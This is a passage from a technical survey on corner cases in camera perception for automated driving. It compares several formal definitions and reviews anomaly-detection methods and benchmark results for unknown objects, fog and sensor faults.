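This definition includes inputs that the network already gets wrong, and inputs near the boundary between two classes that it only narrowly gets right. Heidecker et al. cite the definition under both erroneous behaviour and information gain. How much it covers depends on the largest perturbation allowed. Attackers can usually find a tiny, carefully chosen change that makes an unprotected network err, so almost any ordinary street image would count if the limit were generous.

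Heidecker et al. combine several of these ideas in their own definition. In words, a corner case is relevant to the task, the model's prediction for it is very uncertain, and more examples of it in training should improve the model. In symbols, *x* is a corner case if

min_ŷ ∫ w(x, y, c) · l(y, ŷ) · p(y | x) dy > τ

Here *y* is a possible true answer and *ŷ* is the answer given. The loss *l* is the penalty for answering *ŷ* when the truth is *y*, and p(y | x) is the probability of *y* given the image *x*. The weight *w* is how much the case matters, and it can depend on the context *c*, such as the distance to the object or the weather. The developer chooses the threshold τ. The published formula has "arg min", which would return an answer instead of a loss, but the text describes the loss of the best answer, so the formula should presumably have "min".

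Suppose the network gives a 60% probability that a blurry shape is a pedestrian and a 40% probability that nothing is there. A wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one a loss of 0, so the best answer is "pedestrian", with an expected loss of 0.4. A shape 8 metres ahead with a weight of 5 then has a weighted loss of 2, while one 80 metres ahead with a weight of 0.5 has a weighted loss of 0.2. With a threshold of 1, only the nearby shape is a corner case, though the network's uncertainty is the same for both.

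In this example, the weight depends only on distance, but the formula also lets it depend on the true answer. Suppose that missing the nearby pedestrian has a weight of 10 and a false alarm has a weight of 1. Answering "nothing" now has an expected loss of 6, but answering "pedestrian" still has an expected loss of only 0.4. The minimum drops to 0.4, so the nearby shape is no longer a corner case. With these weights, the minimum can't exceed 10/11, or about 0.91, whatever probability the network gives, so no shape at that distance could pass a threshold of 1. This happens because the formula measures the expected loss of the best answer, which stays low if one answer has a low loss even when it is wrong.

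The choice of weights matters just as much in the toy problem that Heidecker et al. use to illustrate the definition, which has two classes and two features. Without weights, the expected loss was high along the boundary between the classes, where they didn't consider many of the samples corner cases, and low for some important samples further away. Adding a weight function that emphasised the important areas produced the intended result, but this required knowing beforehand which areas were important. Heidecker et al. left a test on a real perception task to future work. Breitenstein and colleagues had already used relevance weights in 2023 to evaluate segmentation networks, but not to decide what counts as a corner case.

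It is also unclear which probability p(y | x) stands for. At the tunnel exit from the first example, the image may be completely white. If *p* is the true probability, the expected loss stays high however much the network learns, because a white image doesn't show whether there is a car ahead. Researchers call uncertainty *aleatoric* when it comes from randomness or missing information that more training can't remove, and *epistemic* when it comes from a lack of knowledge that more data can reduce, as with the bear. On this reading, the tunnel exit is a corner case under the formula but not under the verbal definition, which requires that more examples would help.

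If *p* is the model's own estimate, the result can change with training, as the verbal definition requires. But then the formula misses confident mistakes. Suppose the network gives a 1% probability that there is a person 8 metres ahead. The best answer is "nothing", and with the weight of 5 from before, the expected loss is 0.05, far below the threshold. If there is a person, the actual weighted loss is 5. Developers can find this mistake with labelled test images, but a car can't find it this way on the road, where it has no labels.

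Heidecker et al. recommend *calibration*, which adjusts the model's probabilities until they match how often it is right, but warn that it is useless if the data on the road differ from the data used to calibrate the model. An unknown object creates such a difference.

### Failures that start inside the system

The method layer of *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* was an earlier attempt to include the model in the taxonomy. The other layers contain things people can readily observe, such as a dead pixel or an animal. Bogdoll and colleagues explain that the method layer covers cases that arise because a model reaches its limits, for example due to incomplete training data. Such cases can involve ordinary objects. If a network fails to separate a green shirt from a green hedge, a developer may notice the failure without being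 able to explain it.

Heidecker et al. divided this layer into three levels in 2024, based on the stages of developing a model.

- The input level covers problems with the data, including wrong labels, classes with too few examples, and noise that an attacker has designed to change the output.
- The model level covers high epistemic uncertainty and weaknesses that come from the network's architecture.
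- The deployment level covers mismatches between the conditions the developers trained for and the conditions on the road. It also covers faults in the setup, such as a missing sensor signal.

All three levels can apply to one failure. If a network trained in German cities fails on a snowy road in Norway, the training data contained too little snow, the network was uncertain as a result, and somebody deployed it in a place the data didn't cover. The best remedy at all three levels may be to collect images of snow.

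The deployment level is also close to the domain level of the original scheme, but Heidecker et al. separate them by origin. At the domain level, the world has changed, while at the deployment level, the training data covered only part of the world to begin with. A snowy street would be a domain-level case if the snow fell last night, and a deployment-level case if it snows there every winter and nobody collected images of it. They concede that the effect is identical, so the image alone isn't enough to tell the two levels apart. Bad calibration is also hard to place, because their overview table lists it at the model level but the text discusses it under deployment.

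*On Why the System Makes the Corner Case* (Pfeil, Wieland and colleagues, 2022) goes further and makes the system central to the whole classification. According to Bogdoll, it distinguishes three causes: anomalies in the environment, functional constraints inside the system, and the system's internal conditions.

Whether a situation is a corner case can depend on the system. Suppose two cars drive towards the same low sun. One has a camera that copes with large differences in brightness and still shows the street, while the other has a cheaper camera whose image turns white. The environment is the same, so only the difference between the systems explains why one car has a problem.

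This view has some empirical support. Bogdoll compared two models that had learned the same lidar task in different ways and used their disagreements to look for failures. Most of the failures found this way occurred in seemingly normal situations, so a search for unusual scenes would probably have missed many of them.

If every failure counts as a corner case, the term loses much of its meaning. When a programming error makes a network miss ordinary pedestrians, those pedestrians aren't corner cases in any useful sense. Ouyang and colleagues compare corner cases to bugs in traditional software, but they would add the failed inputs to the training data instead of patching the code.

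Bogdoll avoids having to choose by allowing internal and external anomalies to overlap. If a model can't determine whether an ordinary pedestrian is moving, the anomaly is internal. If it fails to detect a pedestrian in a costume that the training data didn't include, the anomaly is both internal and external. This seems sensible, although it means that the category can depend on what a pedestrian is wearing.

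Houben and colleagues likewise conclude that a detector has to account for the model and the input together. They note that this makes it harder to apply findings from one model to another.

### Nearly absent from the training data

Schmidt and colleagues object to definitions that rely on examples, because examples reflect what people find difficult and don't show what a dataset covers. They also criticise relevance weights as ambiguous and too dependent on a specific model. Their alternative uses only the training distribution. If *x* is what the sensor recorded, *y* is its correct label and *D* is the training data, then the recording is a corner case if

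P_D(x, y) ≈ 0

They distinguish two types. A *semantic* corner case contains something new, such as an unknown animal, while the image as a whole looks familiar:

P_D(y) ≈ 0, P_D(x_part) ≈ 0, P_D(x_whole) > 0

A *covariate* corner case shows known things under unfamiliar conditions, such as an ordinary street in fog:

P_D(x_whole) ≈ 0, P_D(y) > 0

Schmidt and colleagues then fit the older levels into the two types.

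| Older level | Type in the new scheme |
|---|---|
| Pixel | Covariate |
| Domain | Covariate |
| Object | Semantic |
| Scene | Semantic according to the text, mainly covariate according to the overview table |
| Scenario: novel, anomalous | Partly semantic, partly covariate |
| Scenario: risky | Neither |

The scene level fits badly because its objects are known. Schmidt and colleagues argue that a known object in an unusual place acts like an unknown object if the model's output depends on location, and otherwise isn't a corner case. By this reasoning, a tree lying across the road may not be a corner case for a network that recognises trees anywhere, even though the car still has to stop for it.

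#### The traffic jam

In their earlier objection about traffic jams, Schmidt and colleagues are responding to Bogdoll and colleagues, who list a jam as an anomaly. A jam is the normal case for Level 3 systems that drive themselves only in jams, so it would be strange to tell their developers to search for rare images of one.

This is a good argument against a fixed list of examples. It is weaker against the standard taxonomy's definition of a collective anomaly, which already depends on the training data. Under Schmidt and colleagues' own definition, a jam could be a corner case for a network that had seen only quiet streets. Both sides could therefore accept what the objection shows, which is that whether a jam is normal or anomalous depends on the training data.

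#### What counts as close to zero?

If P_D is literally the empirical distribution of the training data, the formula P_D(x, y) ≈ 0 makes every new recording a corner case, even the next frame of a training video. That distribution gives each of the N training images a probability of 1/N and every other image a probability of zero. Even a small greyscale image of 256 by 512 pixels has 131,072 pixels with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible images has more than 315,000 digits, and no new recording will exactly match a training image.

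The labels have the same problem. In segmentation, the label *y* is the entire mask, and a new street scene almost always has a new mask. The covariate type requires a label that the training data covers, so it would rarely apply if masks had to match exactly. The formula works only if *y* refers to the classes in the mask, such as "road" and "car".

The definition of the semantic type can't be taken literally either. An image with a bear in it can't be more probable than the part that shows the bear, because that part occurs whenever the whole image does. If the part's probability is close to zero, so is the whole image's. The three conditions are consistent only if the probability of the whole image comes from a coarser description that barely reflects the bear.

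Schmidt and colleagues use such a description in practice. To find covariate cases, they pass an image through the first half of a trained segmentation network, the encoder, which turns it into a grid of features. They average each feature over the grid and compare the result with the averages for the training images. One of their methods takes the distance to the 50th-nearest training image:

s = −‖z − z_(50)‖²

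Here *z* is the list of averages for the new image, and z_(50) is the list for that training image. If *s* falls below a threshold λ, the image counts as a covariate corner case.

Suppose the distance is 4 for a street in drizzle, 6 for one in light fog and 20 for one in snow, which gives scores of −16, −36 and −400. With the same training data, fog and snow are both corner cases if the threshold is −25, but only snow is if the threshold is −50.

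The averaging also makes the score insensitive to small objects. If the grid has 2,048 positions and a crate fills four of them, the crate makes up only 0.2% of each average, so even an extremely strange crate could leave the score almost unchanged. Schmidt and colleagues therefore use a separate method for unknown objects, based on the network's uncertainty at each pixel.

So the definition also depends on the model, because the encoder is part of a trained network and a different encoder could place the same foggy street closer to the training images or further away. This weakens the objection that relevance-weighted definitions depend on a specific model. Data-based definitions still have the advantage that nobody has to decide how much a pedestrian at 80 metres matters.

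There is also some risk of circular reasoning. In Schmidt and colleagues' tests, the detector often missed light fog, and they explain that such images differ only slightly from the training data and so aren't clear corner cases. If every miss could be explained this way, no test could show that the detector was wrong. Here they have a separate reason, since light fog also did little harm to the segmentation, but that reason concerns the model's performance, which isn't part of the definition.

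#### Familiar danger

A situation can also be dangerous without being improbable under the training data. Overtaking a cyclist is the standard example of a risky scenario, but a city dataset may contain hundreds of cyclists, so each frame looks familiar and the formula detects no corner case. Schmidt and colleagues accept this because they see such situations as a matter of driving behaviour, not perception.

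Schmidt and colleagues treat hidden road users similarly, as *observability* corner cases. The definition starts from what the sensor recorded, and a person completely hidden behind a trailer isn't in the recording. The car has to infer that someone may be there from earlier frames or general knowledge, for instance that children may run out between parked cars. They leave the treatment of time to future work.

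This limit is reasonable for someone who only wants to improve a segmentation network, but it is a large omission for a taxonomy of what can go wrong on the road, because it excludes some of the most dangerous cases.

### Four images, three verdicts

The table applies the three definitions to four invented images, for a network trained on snow-free daytime images of streets in German cities. For Heidecker et al., *p* is assumed to be the network's own estimate.

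| Image | Bolte and colleagues | Heidecker et al. | Schmidt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crate lies ahead, and the network confidently labels it "road" | No: "road" isn't a relevant class | No: the expected loss is low | Yes, semantic: the training data had no crates |
| A pedestrian suddenly jumps in front of the car, and the network labels them correctly | Yes: relevant, close and unpredicted | No: the network is certain and right | No: pedestrians are familiar |
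| Snow covers an empty road, and the network labels everything correctly | No: there are no moving objects | No: the expected loss is low | Yes, covariate: the training data had no snow |
| A person in green stands by a hedge near the car, and the network is unsure | No: a person standing still is easy to predict | Yes: uncertain and relevant | Probably not: shirts and hedges are familiar |

Each image is a corner case under exactly one definition. The images were chosen to show how the definitions differ, and many real cases would satisfy two or all three. For example, a bear running towards the car might be unpredicted, hard to classify and new. But the differences matter if a team wants to count the corner cases in its recordings, because the count could vary greatly with the definition even if everyone agrees on what the images show.

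The crate is the most worrying case in the table. Two of the three definitions miss it because they rely on the network's own output. The third identifies it but requires a correct label or a detector that can replace one. Only the definition that includes time identifies the pedestrian who jumps out, since nothing is wrong with any single frame.

### Why a list of corner cases ages

Koopman observes that an edge case stops being one after engineers deal with it, and the same is true of corner cases under two of these definitions. Heidecker et al. write that a corner case becomes a common sample once it no longer meets their conditions. Under Schmidt and colleagues' definition, fog stops being a corner case when developers add suitable foggy images to the training data. Bogdoll also notes that anomalies lose that status once they are part of the training.

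The definitions can still disagree about when this happens. Suppose a team adds 20 pictures of bears to a dataset of a million images and retrains the network. Bears are now in the training data but still very rare, so whether they count as corner cases under Schmidt et al.'s definition depends on the threshold. Under Heidecker et al.'s definition, a nearby bear remains a corner case if the network still can't distinguish it from a person, so the number of pictures matters only indirectly.

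Retraining can also make a network worse at something it used to handle, such as telling cyclists from pedestrians. Cyclists might then become corner cases by Heidecker et al.'s definition, but not by Schmidt et al.'s, because the old cyclist pictures are still in the dataset.

White images at tunnel exits would still be a safety problem even if they were common in the training data. If a team added thousands of them, they would no longer be improbable, so they would no longer be corner cases under Schmidt and colleagues' definition. The network might learn to flag these images as unusable, which would be useful, but it still couldn't detect the road in them.

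Some entries in a taxonomy therefore become outdated sooner than others. The nine types can stay the same, because "an object of a kind not seen in training" remains a meaningful category however much data a team collects. The examples under object and domain level are likely to become outdated first, since bears or snow can stop being corner cases once pictures of them are added to the training data. The risky scenarios remain corner cases much longer, because overtaking a cyclist may end in a collision no matter how many cyclists the network has seen.

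A developer who finds "bear on the road" in a catalogue from 2021 can't tell whether bears are still a problem for the current network. The entry would need to name the dataset and the model version, and someone would have to check it again after each retraining. They would search the new training data if corner cases are defined by novelty, or run the new model on pictures of bears if they are defined by errors.

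## Which corner cases can be detected automatically?

Developers use detectors to find corner cases because rechecking a catalogue of them by hand after every retraining would take far too long. A detector computes an anomaly score for a pixel, an image or a stretch of video and flags everything above a threshold. It can search recordings for training data or serve as a warning system in the car. In 2021, Breitenstein and colleagues sorted deep-learning detectors into five families and matched these to the levels of the taxonomy.

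### Five ways to compute a score

Reconstruction methods use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from them. If developers train the network only on images of ordinary streets, it should rebuild roads and cars well but an unfamiliar object, such as a bear, badly. The corner case score is the difference between the original image x and the rebuilt image x̂, for example ‖x − x̂‖².

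Prediction methods, such as Bolte and colleagues' score, apply the same idea to the next frame of a video.

Generative methods learn to produce realistic images. One of them generates a street image from the segmentation mask, and the detector compares it with the camera image. If the segmentation network has labelled a bear as road, the generated image shows asphalt where the bear should be, and the mismatch reveals the error. Other generative methods measure how far a whole set of new images lies from the training images, often using the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if both were piles of soil.

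Confidence-score methods detect anomalies using the segmentation network's class scores. The simplest, maximum softmax, gives each pixel i an anomaly score of 1 − max_s P(i, s), where P(i, s) is the softmax score for class s. If the best class scores 0.95, the anomaly score is 0.05. This requires no retraining, but a bear labeled "person" with a score of 0.95 also gets an anomaly score of 0.05. Some methods therefore train a second output to estimate confidence.

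Bayesian methods, which also belong to this family, run the network T times with random changes, such as switching off some of its units, and check whether the answers agree:

disagreement = H(average answer) − average of H(single answers)

H is the entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. Suppose two runs both give one pixel a 50% chance of being road and 50% of being sidewalk. For another pixel, the first run gives 90% road and 10% sidewalk, and the second gives the reverse. The average prediction is the same for both pixels, with an entropy of 0.69, but the disagreement between the runs is 0 for the first pixel and 0.37 for the second. Only the second pixel's result suggests a lack of knowledge that more training data might reduce.

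Feature extraction methods use the values inside a network. Some train a classifier on these values, for example to separate overexposed images from normal ones. Others, such as the nearest-neighbour score of Schmidt and colleagues, measure how far an image's values are from those of the training images.

### The 2021 recommendations and what came after

The table summarizes the advice for each type.

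| Type | Suggested approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Global outlier | Feature extraction with a classifier | The fault affects much of the image and varies little |
| Local outlier | Prediction | A dead pixel stays put while the scene moves |
| Domain shift | Distances between sets of features, or generative methods | The measure should also work for new domains |
| Single-point anomaly | Confidence scores or generative methods | The result should mark the pixels of objects nobody can list |
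| Contextual anomaly | Bayesian confidence scores, plus data on where each class usually appears | Uncertainty may show where an object is out of place |
| Collective anomaly | Counting the objects of each class | Each object is normal on its own |
| All scenario types | Prediction | Each frame may look normal on its own |

Breitenstein and colleagues based these pairings on published results and on reasoning, because no common test covered all the levels. They had doubts about pure reconstruction, which had given less meaningful results for unknown objects and less faithful ones for scenarios. They preferred detectors trained only on normal data.

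The table is now mainly of historical interest, at least for unknown objects, the focus of most later work. According to *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026), early methods relied on the uncertainty of convolutional networks. Mask transformers, which classify whole regions instead of single pixels, then overtook them. Many recent methods build on foundation models, large networks trained on huge general image collections. Feature extraction and confidence scores are thus still used, in new combinations, while reconstruction has become less common.

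SAFe itself combines several families. Two frozen foundation networks turn an image into grids of features. For each of the 19 Cityscapes classes *y*, a trained model estimates how probable a feature vector *z* is, and the detector adds up the results:

p(z) = Σ_y p(z | y) · P(y)

A low p(z) means the spot resembles none of the known classes. The detector then uses SAM 3, a general segmentation model, to divide the image into regions, and averages the scores within each region so that an object such as a crate gets a single score instead of a speckled pattern of scores. Finally, it prompts SAM 3 to segment everything that matches "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" or "sky", and assigns those areas the lowest score in the image.

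### How to read the results

The *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC) is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen corner case higher than a randomly chosen normal input. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. The *false positive rate at 95% recall* (FPR95) is the percentage of normal inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of the corner cases, so a lower value is better.

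Neither number depends on how rare the corner cases are, which can make a detector seem better than it is. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of road images with about 326 normal road pixels for every obstacle pixel. On these images, a detector with an FPR95 of 1% would flag more than three road pixels for each obstacle pixel it found, so about 77% of the flagged pixels would be false alarms. Tests of unknown objects therefore also report *average precision* (AP). Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are really anomalous, and AP averages it over thresholds from strict to lenient.

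### Weather, countries and broken cameras

To test whether domain shifts can be detected, Schmidt and colleagues trained two segmentation networks, U3HS and Prior2Former, on Cityscapes, which has no bad-weather images. They then measured how well several detectors separated Cityscapes images from those in five other datasets. One detector used the nearest-neighbour score. Another fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which represents the training features as overlapping bell-shaped clouds, and flagged images that fell outside them. The baseline was each network's uncertainty averaged over all pixels.

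| Images | Main difference | FPR95, mixture model | AUROC, mixture model | AUROC, averaged uncertainty of U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Driving Dataset | Another country | 0.79% | 99.78% | 9.51% |
| A2D2 | Another dataset from Germany | 0.59% | 99.86% | 37.02% |
| ACDC | Real fog, rain, snow and night | 0.33% | 99.89% | 29.52% |
| Rainy Cityscapes | Artificial rain | 4.53% | 99.07% | 44.58% |
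| Foggy Cityscapes | Artificial fog | 64.11% | 84.50% | 50.22% |

The nearest-neighbour scores had AUROCs within one percentage point of the mixture model's on every set. Averaged uncertainty from U3HS failed, with an AUROC of 9.51% on Indian streets, which means that it was usually lower for an Indian street than for a Cityscapes one. Schmidt and colleagues explain that U3HS's uncertainty output is designed for small unknown objects, and that averaging discards the spatial pattern.

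The near-perfect results may partly reflect differences between cameras. The first three sets come from other cameras, so a detector could separate them by colour or sharpness alone. A2D2 is the best evidence for this, because Schmidt and colleagues appear to treat it as the minor domain shift, yet the detector separates it about as well as the Indian images. The two sets made by adding rain or fog to Cityscapes images have the lowest scores, and Schmidt and colleagues suggest that camera differences explain the slightly lower result for rain. A new camera is also a domain shift, so it isn't a mistake to flag one, but doing so doesn't show that the detector would detect snow in images from the car's usual camera.

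The fog test was better controlled because only the fog had changed. Schmidt and colleagues also tested each of the three fog densities separately. In the standard fog model, the contrast of an object *d* metres away is multiplied by exp(−βd), where β is the fog density.

| Density β | Contrast left at 50 m | FPR95 | AUROC | Mean IoU, Prior2Former | Mean IoU, U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 78% | 84.25% | 67.81% | 75.79% | 58.81% |
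| 0.01 | 61% | 44.82% | 87.21% | 73.64% | 56.18% |
| 0.02 | 37% | 6.96% | 98.50% | 68.49% | 51.89% |

The three AUROC values average 84.5%, the figure for fog in the first table. That figure looks mediocre because it averages poor detection of light fog with good detection of dense fog. Segmentation accuracy, measured by mean intersection over union (IoU), fell as the fog became easier to detect. Schmidt and colleagues report a correlation of at least 0.97 between FPR95 and accuracy, but it is based on three points, and three unrelated points would line up that well about one time in six. Fog dense enough to harm segmentation is plausibly also easier to detect, but this test alone is weak evidence for that.

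To simulate sensor faults, Schmidt and colleagues covered part of each image with a white box. Detection improved steadily as the box grew from 0.7% to 11.9% of the image, and the detector always found larger boxes. It didn't reliably find boxes smaller than 0.7%, and Schmidt and colleagues left them out of the analysis. In a full-size Cityscapes image, 0.7% is a square about 120 pixels wide, so a few dead pixels would almost certainly have gone undetected. A detector that compares frames, as Breitenstein and colleagues suggest, should find dead pixels more easily.

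Some benchmarks for image faults don't test whether a detector would flag the affected images. WildDash, a collection of difficult road images, instead lists how much such faults reduce segmentation quality. One network's score drops by 15% in overexposed images and by 24% in underexposed ones.

### Lost cargo in the fog

Schmidt and colleagues assessed unknown objects mainly with example images, in which both networks marked a frisbee and a bear. For quantitative results, they refer to the papers that introduced the networks. They did measure one combination of levels, by adding artificial fog to Lost and Found, a dataset of small obstacles on German roads. A detector then had to detect both the obstacles and the fog.

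| Fog density | Obstacles, U3HS: AP / FPR95 | Obstacles, Prior2Former: AP / FPR95 | Fog, mixture model: AUROC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% / 26.1% | 66.6% / 16.8% | – |
| 0.005 | 51.7% / 45.4% | 67.6% / 16.0% | 60.5% / 92.3% |
| 0.01 | 49.6% / 43.8% | 68.2% / 15.3% | 70.3% / 84.6% |
| 0.02 | 50.1% / 40.8% | 69.6% / 17.6% | 88.2% / 47.8% |

The lightest fog raised U3HS's false positive rate from 26.1% to 45.4%, though denser fog didn't raise it further. A developer who tested lost cargo and fog separately could miss this effect. Prior2Former's results hardly changed, and its average precision rose slightly. Perhaps the fog hid background details that had caused false alarms, but Schmidt and colleagues call the network more robust.

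The mixture model detected the fog less well here than in Cityscapes, with an AUROC of 88.2% compared with 98.5% at the highest density. The same disturbance can therefore be easier or harder to detect depending on the images it is added to.

### Unknown objects

Researchers mostly test the detection of unknown objects on three public benchmarks. Lost and Found, from 2016, was recorded with the same setup as Cityscapes. Chan and colleagues criticise its labels because some are wrong and others mark children and bicycles as anomalies, even though Cityscapes contains both.

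Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) built three test sets for *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*. For the first, they relabelled part of Lost and Found and removed the children and bicycles. For the second, they pasted objects such as cows and sofas into Cityscapes images. The third used new objects from the internet every three months, so that nobody could tune a detector to a fixed list. They found no method accurate enough for safety-critical use at the time.

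SegmentMeIfYouCan uses only real photographs and has two tracks. In the anomaly track, methods must detect objects outside the Cityscapes classes, anywhere in the image. In the obstacle track, they must detect anything that lies on the road, whether or not its class is known. Participants submit their results to a server and never get the test labels.

| Test set | Images | Kinds of object | Anomalous pixels |
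|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 1,203 | 9 | 0.12% |
| Fishyscapes Static (pasted objects) | 1,000 | 12 | – |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 275 | – | – |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 100 | 26 | 13.83% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 327 | 31 | 0.12% |

Average precision (AP) depends on how common the anomalies are, so random guessing would score about 14% on the anomaly track and 0.3% on the obstacle track. An AP of 90% is therefore more impressive on the obstacle track.

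*LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) compares many recent detectors. The table combines some of its figures with results from *OoDDINO* (2025) and *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026), whose detector is called VL-Anomaly.

| Detector | Anomaly track: AP / FPR95 | Obstacle track: AP / FPR95 | Fishyscapes Lost & Found: AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax (2017) | 28.0% / 72.0% | 15.7% / 16.6% | See below |
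| RbA (2023) | 90.9% / 11.6% | 91.8% / 0.5% | 70.8% |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3% / 2.0% | 93.2% / 0.2% | 74.8% |
| MultiShiftSeg (2024) | 91.9% / 4.9% | 95.3% / 0.07% | – |
| OoDDINO (2025) | 85.6% / 7.7% | 94.5% / 0.05% | 93.1% |
| UEM (2025) | 95.6% / 4.7% | 94.4% / 0.1% | – |
| PixOOD (2026) | 68.9% / 54.3% | 88.9% / 0.3% | 93.6% |
| VL-Anomaly (2026) | 95.1% / 3.5% | 91.0% / 0.6% | 69.5% |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6% / 2.5% | 90.6% / 0.07% | 77.8% |

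Detection has improved greatly since the early confidence scores. LARAD has the highest AP on the anomaly track, but it leads UNO by only 0.3 percentage points on 100 images. Delić and colleagues report a new best result for SAFe on the obstacle track.

The ranking of detectors depends heavily on the benchmark. PixOOD has the highest AP in the last column but the lowest of the recent detectors on the anomaly track, where it flags more than half of the normal pixels at 95% recall. LARAD shows nearly the opposite pattern. Mu and colleagues explain that LARAD relies on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated objects.

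Fishyscapes figures from different papers aren't always comparable. For maximum softmax on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, *OoDDINO* reports an AP of 40.3%, while He and colleagues report 1.3%. Different segmentation networks or image sets probably explain the gap, which is larger than most improvements that newer papers report.

#### Detectors that use language

VL-Anomaly uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same feature space. For each known class, the detector combines the segmentation network's confidence with two measures of how well the image matches the class name. The anomaly score is 1 minus the best combined score:

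score = 1 − max_k (0.7 · confidence_k + 0.2 · text match_k + 0.1 · whole-image match_k)

An oddly coloured cloud should still match the word "sky" and so cause fewer false alarms. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, these additions raised AP from 46.0% to 69.5% and FPR95 from 4.4% to 8.4%. Flagged pixels were more often correct overall, but detecting the hardest objects caused more false alarms.

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a detector that uses CLIP without extra training. It reaches an AP of 75.0% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found when its prompts also cover out-of-distribution objects. Language helps, but neither detector has the best overall results. SAFe uses text only to remove false alarms.

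#### Why a score of 95% can still miss objects

If an image shows a cow of 50,000 pixels and five ducks of 200 pixels each, a detector that finds only the cow finds 98% of the anomalous pixels but only one of the six animals. Chan and colleagues therefore also score each connected patch as a unit, whatever its size. By this measure, VL-Anomaly's F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms, is 48.7% on the anomaly track and 70.1% on the obstacle track, far below its pixel scores.

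Even detecting patches may not be enough. *Anomaly Instance Segmentation*, the page of a newer benchmark called OoDIS, argues that planning and tracking need each unknown object identified separately. For example, two crates side by side may form a single patch, even if one is rolling away from the other.

Even at an FPR95 of 0.07% on the obstacle track, about a fifth of the flagged pixels are ordinary road, because there are 326 road pixels per obstacle pixel. These false alarms do little harm along the edge of a real obstacle, but if they form a separate patch, the car may brake unnecessarily.

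A car can use only detectors that run fast enough. Mu and colleagues list one multi-stage detector that takes 0.28 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost four metres. LARAD takes 0.07 seconds, during which the car travels about one metre, though it ran on a different graphics card. The slower detector might be adequate for searching recordings in a laboratory.

### Known objects in the wrong place

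Unknown objects often have unfamiliar textures, and detectors can learn to rely on them. Mu and colleagues argue that this reliance on texture makes detectors miss scene-level cases, such as a traffic cone that is harmless at the roadside but dangerous in the lane. To correct this, they created more than 6,000 training images by moving background objects from Cityscapes images onto the road. Adding these images raised LARAD's AP on RoadAnomaly, another public test set, from 92.1% to 94.1%.

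The gain is real, but it doesn't show how well LARAD detects misplaced objects, because the score doesn't separate familiar objects from unfamiliar ones. The obstacle track is closer to a scene-level test because obstacles count whether or not their class is known. But Chan and colleagues chose obstacles that are also anomalous objects, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps, so a detector can score well by detecting unfamiliar objects.

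Some techniques that help detect unknown objects could make detection worse at the scene level. SAFe gives everything that matches "vegetation" the lowest score, which removes false alarms from trees beside the road. The same step could also make it miss a tree that a storm has blown onto the street.

*Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) describes a way to detect obstacles without identifying them. A general segmentation model, SAM 2, outlines the road, and the detector treats areas with low road confidence as possible obstacles. A second model estimates depth, and the detector discards any area at about the same depth as the road around it, such as a manhole cover. This could work for a fallen tree as well as for a crate, but it would also flag an ordinary car ahead, so the automated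 vehicle would still need another way to tell normal traffic from misplaced objects.

Collective anomalies have even less test data. The labels in these benchmarks mark anomalous pixels rather than unusual quantities, so they can't show whether a detector would notice a demonstration or an unusual number of road signs.

### Events over time

In 2021, Breitenstein and colleagues noted that scenario detection still lacked suitable metrics. A test would have to score both when and where a corner case happens. They suggested labelling each frame in a given period and giving more weight to pedestrians and cyclists who are just coming into view.

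Some newer benchmarks use video, but mainly to test whether a detector can follow an unknown object from frame to frame. Varghese and colleagues do this by matching overlapping areas in successive frames, and note that tracking has received much less attention than detection in single images. One earlier method also uses future frames, so it can't be used in a moving car. Tracking remains an object-level task. It helps with a crate sliding across the road, but not with a car that cuts in without indicating, because the car is not an unknown object.

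Dashcam accident videos can test whether a detector notices a crash or the seconds before it. But the three scenario types also depend on whether the pattern was known from training, which crash labels don't record. Results on these videos therefore can't show whether novel scenarios are harder to detect than risky ones.

### Does detection get harder from pixel to scenario?

The argument for the order of the levels was theoretical, and later results don't support using that order to predict how hard a particular corner case is to detect, at least for the lower three levels.

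Detection performance varies too much within each level for the level to predict whether a corner case can be detected. At the pixel level, a white box in the tests by Schmidt and colleagues was either undetectable or trivial to detect, depending on its size. At the domain level, the same detector had an AUROC of 67.8% for light fog and 98.5% for dense fog. At the object level, PixOOD's average precision was 68.9% on one benchmark and 93.6% on another.

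The foggy Lost and Found images allow the most direct comparison because they contain both a domain shift and unknown objects. The FPR95 was higher for the fog than for the obstacles, although the standard order puts fog at a lower level, which should be easier to detect. In the lightest fog, it was 92.3% for the fog and 16.0% for the obstacles with Prior2Former. In the densest fog, it was 47.8% and 17.6%. The comparison is imperfect because the detectors differ, and the fog rate counts whole images while the obstacle rate counts pixels. Still, it gives no evidence that the lower level is easier to detect.

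The order may still hold for the upper levels, because scene and scenario cases require information that isn't needed to recognise a white image. The benchmarks above can't confirm this, since they don't score contextual, collective or scenario cases separately. A fair test would use the same metric for every level and compare cases that disturb the image to a similar degree, measured for example by how much they reduce segmentation accuracy. For now, the size of the disturbance, the camera and the choice of benchmark predict a detector's score better than the level does.

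## How do taxonomies guide the collection and generation of data?

Developers can use the levels of a corner case taxonomy as a list of data to collect, even if a corner case's level is a poor indicator of how hard it is to detect. The 28 examples that Breitenstein and colleagues published in 2021 already resemble such a list. A person could stage "a leaf lands on the windshield" from that description alone, but a simulator would also need the leaf's size and landing position. A program that searches old recordings would need a description it can compare with their labels.

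### Writing a case down for a machine

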